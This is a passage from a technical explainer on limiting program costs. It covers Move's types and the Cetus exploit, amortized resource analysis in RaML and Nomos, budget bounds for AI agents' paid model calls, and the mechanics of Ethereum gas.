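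The types don't check a module's own arithmetic either. In the bank example, the deposit function is supposed to issue a credit equal to the coin it receives. Blackshear and colleagues point out that Move would also accept a version that always issues a credit of 7. The bank still cannot break the rules of the coin module, so the error affects only the bank and its customers.

### The Cetus exploit

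An error of this kind caused Cetus, a large exchange on the Sui blockchain, to lose much of its holdings in May 2025. Cetus runs pools of tokens that traders buy from and sell to. To join a pool, a customer specifies an amount of liquidity, which measures a share of the pool, and the contract calculates how many coins to charge for it. When customers leave, they give up their liquidity and receive coins.

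For a position between two prices, the charge in the first token is

L × (p₂ − p₁) × 2⁶⁴ ÷ (p₁ × p₂)

where L is the liquidity and p₁ and p₂ encode the square roots of the two prices. The contract multiplies by 2⁶⁴ by shifting the binary number 64 places to the left. Its numbers have 256 binary digits, so the result fits only if the number was below 2¹⁹² before the shift. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack*, an analysis by a blockchain security firm, explains that addition and multiplication in Move stop the program if a result is too large, but a left shift silently drops the excess digits.

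Cetus's developers knew that shifts needed a check, and used the library function `checked_shlw` for it. The function should have rejected every number from 2¹⁹² upwards, but because of a wrong constant it rejected only numbers above 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹², a threshold about 18 billion billion times too high.

On 22 May an attacker asked for a liquidity of about 10³⁴, chosen so that L × (p₂ − p₁) came out just above 2¹⁹². The shift dropped the leading digit and left a tiny remainder. After division and rounding, the contract charged one unit of the token, when correct arithmetic would have given about 3 × 10²⁵. The attacker then returned the liquidity in several steps and received the pool's coins in exchange. In the transaction that Dedaub traced, the attacker also borrowed 10 million haSUI, one of the pool's tokens, repaid the loan, and kept about 5.7 million SUI, the blockchain's own currency.

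Cetus gave the same cause in its incident report, an incorrect overflow check in an open-source library. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) puts the loss at about $223 million and ranks it as the year's largest theft from decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts).

None of these accounts describes a copied or forged coin. Every coin the attacker took came out of a pool through functions that the exchange had written for customers, so the linear types seem to have worked as intended. The false value was the liquidity figure, an ordinary number that Cetus's own code had to keep in proportion to the coins. The type system did not check that proportion.

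Human review nearly prevented the theft. According to Dedaub, the auditing firm OtterSec found a very similar error in early 2023, in a version of the code for Aptos, and recommended a checked shift. The team introduced the wrong constant when it moved the code to Sui a couple of months later, and further audits missed it. The last audit, *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), is dated 11 April, less than six weeks before the attack, and lists only three findings, all informational. Dedaub thinks the auditors may not have had the mathematical library within their scope. ChainCatcher reported that Cetus fixed the error by correcting the constant to 2¹⁹² and changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".

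Much of the money was recovered by means outside the type system. According to QuillAudits' *Cetus Protocol Exploit* (2025), the attacker had moved about $62 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators, who operate the computers that process its transactions, froze the rest. Validators with 90.9% of the voting stake then agreed to take the frozen coins from the attacker's accounts. Cyfrin, another security firm, reports that Cetus's reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation covered the missing part. This was fortunate for customers, but it also shows that a coin's owner has to trust the validators as well as the types, because Move's rules restrict the programs on the blockchain, while a large enough majority of validators can change what the blockchain accepts.

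### Checking the arithmetic with the Move Prover

Move has a separate tool for properties that its types cannot express. With the Move Prover, a programmer gives each function conditions like those in the text-message proof, and the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them for every input. Blackshear and colleagues report that it verified such conditions for several of Libra's standard modules. For `withdraw`, a natural condition would be

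new balance = old balance − amount, and value of the new coin = amount

A module that holds an agent's budget could include the condition that total spending never exceeds B. The proof would then cover the running total, which the programmer has to track because linear types don't.

For `checked_shlw`, the condition would be that the function reports an overflow exactly when its input is at least 2¹⁹². The faulty code violates this at 2¹⁹² itself. But a programmer who copied the wrong constant into the condition would have proved the wrong property. It would have been safer to specify the charge for liquidity by its formula, using whole numbers of unlimited size. That condition doesn't mention shifts, so its author wouldn't have to suspect a bug in them. But it contains products of several variables, which automatic solvers often handle badly.

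## Resource Aware ML: deriving a cost bound before the program runs

With Granule's grades or the Move Prover, a programmer writes down a limit and the tool checks it. Automatic amortized resource analysis, or AARA, works out the limit from the program. Given how much of a resource each basic operation uses, it can analyse a function that processes invoices and return a formula such as "two calls per invoice". It reduces the problem to linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly, and so avoids the products of variables that cause trouble for the Move Prover's solvers.

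Hofmann and Jost (2003) introduced the method in *Static prediction of heap space usage for first-order functional programs* to predict how much memory a program needs. Jost reported in *lfd infer* that the first implementation was efficient and found bounds for a large range of example programs. Those bounds could grow only in proportion to the input. Jan Hoffmann (not the Hofmann of the 2003 paper) and colleagues later extended the method to polynomial bounds and built Resource Aware ML, or RaML, which analyses programs in a subset of OCaml. RaML can bound any resource that a program uses in countable amounts, including paid calls.

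### Potential

AARA automates a technique that Sleator and Tarjan devised for calculating costs by hand. It assigns a non-negative number, the potential, to every state of a running program. Each step has to obey one rule:

potential before the step ≥ cost of the step + potential after it

Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φₙ for the potential after n steps, and c₁, …, cₙ for the costs. The rule gives c₁ ≤ Φ₀ − Φ₁, c₂ ≤ Φ₁ − Φ₂, and so on. When we add these up, the potentials in the middle cancel:

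c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ Φ₀ − Φₙ ≤ Φ₀

The initial potential is therefore an upper bound on the total cost, so a program whose initial potential is at most B stays within the budget B. Potential works like prepaid credit, but it exists only in the analysis, and the program doesn't track credit or cost as it runs.

AARA records potential in types. A list of type L^q(A) has elements of type A and carries q units of potential for each one, so a list v has potential q × |v|, where |v| is its length. A list of three invoices with type L²(Invoice) carries six units, and an empty list carries none. A function's type also has two constants, the extra potential it needs when it starts and the amount left over when it returns.

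### One paid call per invoice

The function below calls a model to label each invoice in a list. The instruction `tick 1` marks a cost of one unit, here one paid call, and `x :: rest` is a list with first element `x` and remaining elements `rest`.

```
let rec label invoices =
  match invoices with
  | []        -> []
  | x :: rest -> tick 1; ask_model x :: label rest
```

The analysis starts by giving the function a type with four unknown, non-negative numbers. The argument has type L^q(Invoice) and the result has type L^r(Label). The function needs p extra units at the start and leaves p′ at the end.

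If the list is empty, the function has p units and must leave p′, so

p ≥ p′

If the list has a first invoice, removing it from the list releases its q units, so p + q are available. The function pays 1 for the model call and p to call itself on the rest of the list. That second call leaves p′. The function then puts r units on the new label and must still have p′ at the end:

p + q − 1 − p + p′ − r ≥ p′

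This simplifies to

q ≥ 1 + r

The rest of the list still has type L^q(Invoice), as the recursive call requires. The analysis therefore needs only these two inequalities, however many times the function calls itself.

A linear programming solver now looks for the smallest initial potential that satisfies them. If nothing later in the program needs potential from the labels, r and p′ can be zero, and the solution is q = 1 and p = 0. The argument's type is L¹(Invoice), and the bound is

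p + q × |list| = |list|

Now suppose a second function, `review`, makes one paid call for each label, and the program runs `review (label invoices)`. By the same reasoning, `review` needs a list of type L¹(Label). The labels must therefore carry at least one unit each, so r ≥ 1. Since q ≥ 1 + r, the smallest possible q is now 2. The invoices need the type L²(Invoice), and the bound is 2 × |list|. For three invoices, the potential develops as follows:

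| Stage | Calls paid for | Potential left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6, on the invoices |
| After `label` | 3 | 3, on the labels |
| After `review` | 6 | 0 |

At $0.20 a call, three invoices cost at most $1.20. *Resource-Aware Session Types for Digital Contracts* (Das, Balzer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same types to a function that applies interest to a list of account balances, with one multiplication per balance. The list needs type L¹ if the program applies interest once, and L² if it applies interest again to the result.

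### Dividing the potential of a shared list

A program might instead go over the original invoices twice, once to label them and once to audit them, so the variable `invoices` would appear in two places. If both places could use the same list at type L¹(Invoice), the analysis would count |list| units as enough for 2 × |list| calls, and the bound would be false.

AARA therefore lets a program copy the data but makes it divide the potential. A list of type L^(q₁+q₂)(A) can serve as one list of type L^q₁(A) and another of type L^q₂(A). If each of the two passes needs L¹, the original list again needs L². Granule adds up the uses of a permission in the same way. An invoice can appear any number of times in the program, unlike a Move coin, because the rule against copying applies only to the invoice's potential.

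A program may leave potential unused, for example if it skips the paid call for some invoices, so potential is affine. If potential were linear, every path through a program would have to cost the same, as Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026) point out in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*. Ngo, Dehesa-Azuara and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Synthesizing Constant-Resource Implementations with Types*, use linear potential to prove that a program's cost does not depend on secrets such as a password. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes longer the more characters are right before it, so an attacker can time the check and guess the password one character at a time.

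### Polynomial bounds

A program that finds duplicate invoices by calling a model on every pair makes n(n − 1)/2 calls for n invoices, or 45 calls for ten. No fixed number of units per invoice can cover these calls for lists of every length.

RaML solves the problem by also putting potential on pairs. A list of type L^(q₁,q₂)(A) carries q₁ units for each element and q₂ for each pair of elements, so its potential is

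q₁ × n + q₂ × n(n − 1)/2

When a function removes the first element, that element's q₁ units become available. The element also formed a pair with each remaining element, and the q₂ units of each pair pass to the remaining element in it. Each remaining element now has q₁ + q₂ units, so the rest of the list has type L^(q₁+q₂, q₂)(A).

The duplicate finder needs an input list of type L^(0,1)(Invoice). After it removes the first invoice, the rest of the list has type L^(1,1)(Invoice). The program uses this remaining list twice, once to compare the first invoice with each of the others, and once to look for duplicates among those others. The comparisons need L^(1,0) and the further search needs L^(0,1), and these add up to exactly L^(1,1).

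The bound is quadratic in n, but n doesn't appear in the inequalities. Their unknowns are the coefficients q₁ and q₂, which the analysis only adds. Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann (2023), in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*, explain that this also holds for higher powers if the types count groups of three elements, four elements and so on. The user sets the highest power RaML tries. In more recent versions, bounds can also include the product of two lists' lengths, which a program needs if it compares every invoice with every bank payment.

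### What the bound guarantees

The soundness theorem connects the types to what happens when the program runs. Pham and Hoffmann (2021), in *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis*, state it for a program that finishes with a result v at a total cost of n:

n ≤ p + Φ(inputs) − p′ − Φ(v)

Here p and p′ are again the constant amounts before and after, and Φ gives the potential of the data. The inequality holds for every input. Ngo and colleagues used the proof checker Agda to verify the proof for linear bounds. Chu and colleagues prove a step-by-step version, in which a program that starts with enough potential never reaches a `tick` that needs more than it has left. That version also covers runs that never end.

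The theorem covers only ticks, so the analysis doesn't count a paid call that has no tick. One way to prevent this is to put the tick inside the only function that can make paid calls.

The bound also handles refunds safely, because AARA treats a refund as a tick with a negative cost. A program that buys a $3 ticket and then returns it must have three units before the purchase, and it gets them back after the return. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (Kahn and Hoffmann, 2021) explains that the potential of a function's argument bounds peak spending. The argument's potential minus the result's potential bounds the net cost.

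### Programs without a useful bound

Because of the halting problem, the analysis will always fail to find a bound for some programs with a finite cost. Pham and Hoffmann show that every function computable in polynomial time still has at least one implementation for which AARA finds a bound. But their proof constructs that implementation from a known time bound, and it doesn't show how to rewrite a program that RaML has rejected.

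AARA works best when cost depends on the shape of the data, such as the length of a list, and is less effective when the values in the data decide what the program does. For example, a binary search of a balanced tree with 1,023 nodes follows a single path of ten nodes, determined by the values along the way. Standard AARA cannot determine in advance which branch the search will take, so it assigns potential to both and gives a bound based on all 1,023 nodes.

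Kahn and Hoffmann developed an extension that keeps open several ways of distributing the potential until the program takes a branch. They tested it on the memory that function calls use in OCaml's library for sets. The extension found bounds for 36 of 37 functions, and 30 of those bounds were tighter than RaML's.

Knoth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Resource Types*, let the potential of an element depend on its value. If a program calls a model only for invoices above $1,000, each invoice could carry

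if amount > 1000 then 1 else 0

The bound is then the number of large invoices instead of the number of all invoices. Knoth and colleagues show the benefit with insertion sort, which is fast on lists that are already nearly in order. RaML bounds it at (n² + n)/2 steps, whatever the order. Liquid resource types can express a bound that depends on how many pairs of elements are out of order, but the programmer has to state the bound, which the tool then checks automatically.

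Grosen and colleagues extended AARA to more kinds of data, including trees in which a node may have any number of branches, such as nested folders. Earlier versions could not handle these trees, and assigned potential to even a binary tree as if it were a list of its nodes. The new types can describe the shape of such trees, and the analysis still needs only linear programming.

### Errors and requests for help

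Until 2026, AARA also couldn't analyse programs that recover from errors. Many languages let a function stop early by raising an exception, which passes control to a handler elsewhere in the program. An agent's code might use a handler to call a second model when the first fails, and that second call also costs money.

Chu and colleagues solved this by putting potential on the exception. The code that raises it must supply enough units to pay for the handler. One of their examples is a program that calculates the distance from a point to each of n vectors, which are lists of numbers. The program pays one unit per vector and one unit per number it reads. If a vector is longer than the point, the program raises an exception, and the handler costs one more unit. A simple count would add a unit for every vector, in case each one raises an exception:

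2n + total length of the vectors

But an exception means that the program has stopped before the end of the vector. At least one number still has its unit, which can pay for the handler. The analysis finds this saving and proves the lower bound

n + total length of the vectors

The same work covers effects, here meaning requests that a program sends to a handler. The handler can answer and let the program continue. The type of each effect specifies how much potential goes with the request and how much comes back. A paid tool call has the same form, so its type could include its price. The handler may resume the program only once per request, because otherwise the program could use its remaining potential twice.

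Chu and colleagues tested their tool, RaML+, on 21 small programs they wrote for the purpose. It found the best possible bound for 20, while the original RaML could analyse only six. The one failure was intentional. It was a queue in which each operation uses more resources as the queue grows, so no fixed amount per request can cover it. None of the exception programs took longer than 0.13 seconds.

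### Code that carries its bound

In *The Implementation of a Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage*, Jost (2004) names proof-carrying code, the subject of the MOBIUS project, as the application of the original analysis. The analysis was part of Mobile Resource Guarantees, a European project between Edinburgh and Munich in which programs arrived with a bound that the receiver could check. The researchers certified memory bounds this way.

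AARA suits this purpose because checking a bound is much easier than finding one. For the invoice program, the sender could include the solution q = 1, r = 0, p = 0 and p′ = 0. The receiver would work out the two inequalities from the program's text, insert the numbers and check that 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 1, without needing a solver. Aspinall and colleagues left finding such a compact format for their text-message proofs to later research.

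Das and colleagues brought AARA to smart contracts with the language Nomos. It combines three kinds of types. Linear types protect money and other assets, as in Move. Session types specify which messages a contract and its customers may exchange, and in what order. The third kind carries potential, which limits the gas a contract uses.

The main example is an auction that charges one unit per operation. A visit costs at most 22 units, so the auction's type requires every customer to reserve that amount by sending it at the start. A customer who cancels immediately gets 21 units back, and a losing bidder who collects the returned bid gets 7 back.

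Nomos contracts can also store potential between uses. In one version of a voting contract, each voter pays a little extra towards the final count, so the person who closes the election doesn't pay more when there are more votes.

Das and colleagues wrote nine contracts in Nomos, two of them versions of the same contract. For each one, type checking took less than 0.7 milliseconds and finding the bounds took less than 10 milliseconds. Speed matters because an attacker could clog a blockchain with contracts that are slow to check. The bound matched the actual cost exactly for five contracts and was at most eight units too high for the other four, because some of their branches cost more than others. The prototype priced every operation at one unit, so these results don't show how tight the bounds would be with Ethereum's real prices.

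### GASTAP and existing Ethereum contracts

Few programmers will rewrite a working contract in a new language to get a bound. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) presents GASTAP, which analyses the bytecode of existing Ethereum contracts without using potential. It reconstructs the program's branches and loops, works out how the sizes of the data change, and writes equations for the gas each part uses. A solver then turns the equations into a formula.

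Albert and colleagues collected all the Ethereum contracts whose source code was public in January 2018, a total of 10,796 different files. The tools that reconstruct the program failed on 19% of them. The remaining files contained 29,061 contracts with 258,541 public functions, and GASTAP found a bound on the gas for instructions in 91.85% of these functions. (Ethereum charges separately for a function's temporary memory, where the results were similar.)

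| Result for instruction gas | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Fixed bound | 86.37% |
| Bound that depends on the input or the contract's stored data | 5.48% |
| No answer within one minute | 5.08% |
| Finite cost, but no formula | 2.74% |
| No proof that every loop ends | 0.28% |
| Control flow too complex | 0.05% |

The high coverage partly reflects how people write contracts. Ethereum's safety guidelines discourage functions whose gas use grows with the data, so most functions have a fixed bound, which makes them easy to analyze. Albert and colleagues ran a more detailed test on a lottery contract called EthereumPot. Where the Solidity compiler could calculate a fixed bound, GASTAP's total agreed with it. The compiler returned only "infinite" for six other functions, and GASTAP found formulas for the instruction gas of five of them.

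One of those formulas revealed a likely fault. The function that picks the winner always runs with a gas limit of 400,000. Leaving out three terms that depend on the function's other inputs, its bound for n players is

229,380 + 10,893 × n

For 15 players this gives 392,775, and for 16 it gives 403,668. With 16 or more players, the function could therefore run out of gas, and the lottery would get stuck because nobody can change the limit. Albert and colleagues recommend a maximum of 15 players or a higher limit. Following this recommendation doesn't quite guarantee that the function will have enough gas, because GASTAP found no formula for the function's memory gas.

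The sixth function counts lottery tickets by repeatedly subtracting the minimum bet from the player's payment. If the minimum bet were zero, the loop would never end. The contract sets the minimum when its owner creates it, in code that the blockchain does not keep, so GASTAP could not rule out a minimum of zero. Once Albert and colleagues supplied the missing information, GASTAP found a bound.

### Loops that end when a model decides

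An agent's main loop presents the same difficulty, but there is no missing fact to supply:

```
let rec work state =
  tick 1;
  let next = ask_model state in
  if finished next then next else work next
```

Suppose `work` needs p units at the start. It pays 1 for the model call and may then call itself, which again requires p. The inequality is

p − 1 ≥ p

and no number satisfies it. The invoice function avoided this problem because every call used up an invoice, which brought its own potential. Here the only input to the next round is text from the model, and nothing has put potential on it.

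The programmer can repair the loop by adding a counter that starts at the maximum number of turns and goes down by one each turn. If each turn carries one unit of potential, the bound is the maximum number of turns. Das and colleagues do this in a version of the auction that keeps its bids in a list. The customer sends a number n with enough potential to search n bids, and the contract returns any it doesn't use. For an agent with at most 20 turns and $0.20 per turn, the bound is $4.00. But the programmer chose the 20, so the analysis adds only a proof that the code stays within it, including any helper functions and error handlers that also make paid calls.

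The price must come from outside as well. If a provider raises its price from $0.20 to $0.26, the number of calls in the bound is still correct but the amount in dollars is not, so it is safer to derive the bound in calls and multiply by the current price just before the run. Providers also charge by the model token. To reflect this, a list of documents could have the type L^a(L^b(Token)), with a units for each document and b for each model token in it. The a units would include a fixed charge based on the answer's maximum length.

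### Using the bound to set a reservation

These gaps are a reason to combine a static check with a meter. The bound is a formula based on the size of the input, which is usually known before the first paid call. Suppose an agent has 40 invoices to label and review. The bound is 80 calls, or $16.00 at $0.20 each. If the agent has $10.00 left, the meter can refuse the job before spending anything. If it has $20.00, the meter can reserve $16.00 for the whole job and return what is left at the end. As long as the price is correct, this guarantees that the money won't run out halfway through the list. Reserving money one call at a time does not.

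Smart contracts already allow this combination. *GASOL* (2019), which presents another gas analyser for Ethereum, notes that a contract cannot run out of gas if the user sets a gas limit above the bound. The blockchain still meters every step. Nomos also tracks the exact gas used during the run, so customers don't pay extra when the bound is too high.

Somebody would still have to build a tool for agents, because RaML analyses OCaml and RaML+ analyses Standard ML, while Odersky and colleagues' agents write Scala. The analysis seems fast enough for a compiler to run each time an agent submits code, at least for programs as small as those Chu and colleagues tested. If the compiler found no bound, the meter could fall back on reserving one call at a time.

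If the bound is too high, the agent could also write a program that uses fewer resources. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (Knoth, Polikarpova and colleagues, 2019) describes ReSyn, a tool that writes short programs to fit a given bound and rejects unfinished ones as soon as they exceed it. The paper shows how much a small change can matter with a program that joins three copies of a list. Joining two lists takes one unit for each element of the first list. Joining the second and third copies and then putting the first in front therefore takes two units per element of the original list. Joining the first two copies and then adding the third takes three, because the second join has to go through a list of double length.

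## Ethereum gas: charging a program for every step

Anyone can store a contract on Ethereum, call somebody else's, or write a loop that never ends, and nobody has to find a cost bound before running a program. Ethereum instead meters every transaction in gas and stops a program that uses up its gas.

### Why strangers' programs need a meter

A transaction is a signed request to transfer ether, Ethereum's currency, or to run a contract. Validators take turns collecting transactions into a block every twelve seconds, and the other validators run the same transactions to check the result. An endless loop in a single contract could therefore stall the whole network. Validators cannot reliably recognise every such loop beforehand because of the halting problem.

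A time limit in seconds would not work, because a fast computer might finish a program that a slow one had to abandon, and the two would then disagree about who owns what. The count has to come out the same on every machine. Ethereum therefore gives each operation a price in gas that does not depend on the computer running it. (If a price is too low for the work involved, attackers can slow the network cheaply.)

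Wood's *Ethereum Yellow Paper* defines the meter formally. If g units of gas remain and the next operation costs C, the amount left afterwards is

g′ = g − C

and the operation may run only if C ≤ g. Every operation costs at least 1 gas, apart from a few that end the program. A program that starts with 50,000 gas can therefore take at most about 50,000 steps, whatever loops it contains.

Gas also limits memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*, part of an official specification written as runnable Python code, sets the price of a words of memory, at 32 bytes each, at

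3a + a²/512

The squared term makes large amounts of memory very expensive. A thousand words cost about 5,000 gas. A call that spent the largest gas limit Ethereum now allows entirely on memory would get roughly 2.9 megabytes. The Yellow Paper covers the rules only up to April 2023, so the Python specification is the better guide to the current rules.

### A transaction from start to finish

The sender of a transaction chooses a gas limit, which is the most gas it may use, and a maximum fee, which is the most ether the sender will pay per unit of gas. Ethereum's specification of the Osaka rules, in force since December 2025, handles an ordinary transaction in this order:

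1. The validator checks that the sender's balance covers the gas limit times the maximum fee, plus any ether that the transaction sends. If it doesn't, the transaction cannot go into a block.
2. The validator deducts the gas limit times the actual price, which may be lower than the maximum fee.
3. Out of the gas limit, the validator takes a base cost of 21,000 and a charge for the transaction's input data. The program starts with the rest.
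4. Each operation subtracts its cost from the remaining gas. If too little remains, the program stops.
5. The validator returns the price of any unused gas to the sender.

This is a reservation, with the gas limit as the highest possible cost, so the sender cannot overshoot.

Senders rarely know the exact cost in advance. A static bound like GASTAP's can supply a safe limit, but most wallets simulate the transaction and add a margin in case the contract's data changes before the transaction runs. If the transaction succeeds, Ethereum doesn't charge the sender for any unused margin. Monad, a newer blockchain that runs Ethereum contracts, charges for the whole gas limit under Category Labs' *Monad Initial Specification Proposal* (2025).

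Ethereum also gives refunds for some operations that free storage, such as 4,800 gas for clearing a slot, but only after the program has ended, so the program can't use them to pay for further steps. Refunds cannot exceed a fifth of the gas used. If a transaction uses 50,000 gas and clears three slots, the refunds add up to 14,400 gas but are capped at 10,000. The sender pays for 40,000 gas, but the gas limit must still be at least 50,000.

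### Recording an order for 52,000 gas

Suppose a customer's transaction calls a shop's order contract, which writes the order into a new storage slot. The order contract then calls a separate stock contract, which reads the number of items left and lowers it by one.

*EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the current prices for storage and accounts. A transaction pays extra the first time it touches a storage slot or an account, because the validator's computer has to fetch the data from its database. *EIP-8289* (Wahrstätter, 2026) estimates that these first touches use about 17% of the gas in a block.

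| Item | Gas |
|---|---|
| Base cost | 21,000 |
| Order contract writes to a new slot (2,100 for the first touch and 20,000 for the write) | 22,100 |
| Order contract calls the stock contract for the first time | 2,600 |
| Stock contract reads its count (2,100) and changes it (2,900) | 5,000 |
| Input data and simple instructions (assumed) | 1,300 |
| Total | 52,000 |

Gas prices are usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Eco's *EIP-1559 Explained* puts the network's basic charge at well under 1 gwei per unit of gas in quiet periods of 2026. Suppose the actual price is 0.5 gwei per unit, and the customer has set a gas limit of 60,000 units and a maximum fee of 1 gwei per unit.

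The customer must have at least 60,000 gwei, or 0.00006 ether. The validator deducts 60,000 × 0.5 = 30,000 gwei at the start and returns 8,000 × 0.5 = 4,000 gwei at the end. The order costs 26,000 gwei, or 0.000026 ether.

Now suppose the customer sets the gas limit at 45,000. After the base cost, 24,000 remains, and the new slot uses 22,100 of that. The call needs 2,600, but less than 1,900 is left, so the program stops. The order disappears from storage, and the customer still pays for all 45,000 units of gas, which comes to 0.0000225 ether, or 87% of the price of a successful order.

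Ethereum's developers plan to raise several of these prices in an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which will reach the test network Hoodi on 15 December 2026 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

### Undoing the changes and keeping the fee

The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Interpreter* shows how the reversal works. Before a contract runs, the interpreter saves a snapshot of all balances and storage. If the contract runs out of gas, the interpreter restores the snapshot and sets the remaining gas to zero. The validator deducts the fee before the interpreter takes the snapshot, so restoring the snapshot doesn't return the fee.

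Without the reversal, a sender could choose where somebody else's contract stops. The Solidity bank in the discussion of Move has a withdrawal function that sends a customer's money and then sets the customer's balance to zero. A customer could set a gas limit that covered only the first step, and so receive the money and keep the balance. The reversal prevents this by undoing the payment when the gas runs out.

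Validators have to keep the fee for a failed transaction because they have done the work. If failed transactions were free, an attacker could make every validator run endless loops, up to the highest possible gas limit, without paying.

A contract can also stop deliberately, for example because an item has sold out. It does this with an operation called revert, which undoes the changes in the same way. Unlike running out of gas, a revert does not consume the remaining gas, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Exceptions*. If the order contract reverts after using 30,000 gas, the customer pays for 30,000.

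### Passing gas to another contract

When one contract calls another, it can limit how much of its remaining gas the other may use. If a contract with 100,000 gas left passes on 30,000 and the called contract uses 12,000, the other 18,000 are returned to the caller. If the called contract gets stuck in a loop, it uses up the 30,000, the interpreter undoes its changes, and the caller continues with 70,000. As with Telescript's teleclicks, the allowance comes out of the caller's own, so delegation cannot increase the total. A Telescript engine destroyed an agent that tried to exceed its permit, but in Ethereum the call returns a failure and the calling contract can try something else.

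The caller needs some gas of its own to react, so since 2016 it has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of what is left after the charge for the call itself. If 100,000 gas is left, it can pass on at most 98,438 and must keep at least 1,562.

*Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations* (Buterin, 2016) introduced this rule mainly to end attacks on the call stack, the chain of contracts waiting for their calls to return. RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* explains that a caller could previously pass on all its gas, and the chain was limited to 1,024 calls. An attacker could build a chain nearly that long and then call a victim's contract. If the victim tried to pay somebody through a further call, the payment failed, however much gas was left.

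The limit of 1,024 still exists, but the 63/64 rule puts it out of reach. After 1,024 calls, the fraction of the original gas that can remain is

(63/64)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.0000001

Even the largest transaction Ethereum now allows would have less than 2 gas left at that depth, and each call costs at least 100.

The rule does not guarantee that the reserve is large enough to be useful, or that the caller will use it properly. Suppose the customer in the earlier example sets a gas limit of 50,000. After recording the order and covering the charge for the call, the order contract has about 3,300 gas left. It keeps 51 and passes on the rest. The stock contract uses 2,100 to read its count but does not have the 2,900 needed to change it, so the call fails.

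If the order contract checks the result of the call, it can revert, which removes the order. If it ignores the result, 51 gas is enough for it to finish normally. The transaction then succeeds, with the order recorded but the stock unchanged. A customer could choose 50,000 on purpose to cause this.

In general, let G be the gas that the called contract needs and H the gas that the caller needs afterwards. A sender can find a gas limit at which the inner call runs out and the caller still finishes whenever

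63 × H < G

Solidity makes a contract revert automatically after most kinds of failed call, but its low-level call leaves the programmer to check for failure. If a contract is meant to continue after some failures, the programmer can protect it by having it measure its remaining gas first and make the call only if 63/64 of that gas is at least G.

If a caller asks to pass on 100,000 gas and the rule allows only 60,000, the interpreter still makes the call, but with 60,000. IOV Labs' *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2020) calls the 63/64 rule problematic and proposes a different way to hold gas back. The RSK blockchain adopted the other changes from Buterin's proposal but not the 63/64 rule.

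A caller can also restrict what another contract does by giving it little gas. A call that sends ether costs an extra 9,000 gas, of which the recipient gets 2,300 to run its own code. Solidity's `transfer` function passes on only these 2,300, too little to write to storage or send ether onwards. Programmers long used it against attacks like the one on the DAO, in which the recipient called the withdrawal function again. But this protection depends on the gas costs of operations staying the same. *Understanding gas costs after Berlin*, a guide to a 2021 upgrade, warns that contracts with fixed gas amounts in their code might stop working when these costs change.

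### Limits per transaction and per block

A sender could once set a transaction's gas limit as high as that of a whole block. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴) per transaction, about half of a typical block at the time. Ethereum adopted the cap in the Fusaka upgrade, whose Osaka rules took effect on the main network on 3 December 2025 (Ethereum Foundation, *ethereum.forks.osaka*). Validators now reject any transaction with a higher limit, even if it would have used less gas than the cap.

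The cap makes the worst case easier to predict. A validator with several processors can check several independent transactions at once, but has to run the steps of a single huge one in order. *Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions over six months and found that the cap would mainly affect a small number of sophisticated users, each of whom would have paid less than 0.27 ether extra over the whole period. Some large jobs, such as storing a very big contract, must be redesigned to fit into smaller transactions.

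Each block also has a gas limit, which keeps the total work small enough for validators to check in time. A transaction can enter a block only if its full gas limit fits in the gas that remains, but afterwards only the gas it used counts towards the block's total. If a block has 55,000 gas left, the customer's order with its limit of 60,000 has to wait, even though it would use only 52,000.

Validators set the block gas limit. Each new block can raise or lower it by slightly less than 1/1,024, so doubling it would take a little over two hours. Caspar and Ansgar (2025) point out in *Repricings* that the operations running slowest relative to the gas they use hold the limit down, because a block might contain only those.

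### How Ethereum sets the price of gas

Until 2021, senders bid for space in a block, and each paid what they had bid. The EIP-1559 reform replaced most of the bid with a base fee that is the same for every transaction in a block. Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes the reform's aim as keeping average gas use close to a long-term target while letting single blocks use up to twice that amount.

The target is half the block's gas limit. If a block uses more than that, the base fee rises for the next one, and if it uses less, the fee falls:

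next base fee = base fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

A full block uses twice the gas target and raises the base fee by 12.5%, while an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. The sender can add a priority fee, which goes to the validator that puts the transaction in a block. Ethereum destroys the base fee, so a validator that fills a block with pointless transactions to raise that fee loses money on each one.

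In the example, the price of 0.5 gwei could combine a base fee of 0.4 gwei and a priority fee of 0.1 gwei. Ethereum would then destroy 20,800 of the 26,000 gwei that the order cost, and the validator would receive the other 5,200. If the next eight blocks were all full, the base fee would rise from 0.4 to about 1.03 gwei in a minute and a half. This exceeds the customer's maximum of 1 gwei, so an order that had not yet entered a block would wait at no cost until the fee fell.

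A sender therefore needs both a gas limit and a maximum fee per unit of gas to limit the total fee in ether. With the gas limit of 60,000 units and the maximum fee of 1 gwei per unit, the customer pays at most 60,000 gwei for gas. This is the N × m bound again, with units of gas in place of model calls.

### Wasmtime's fuel and Solana's compute units

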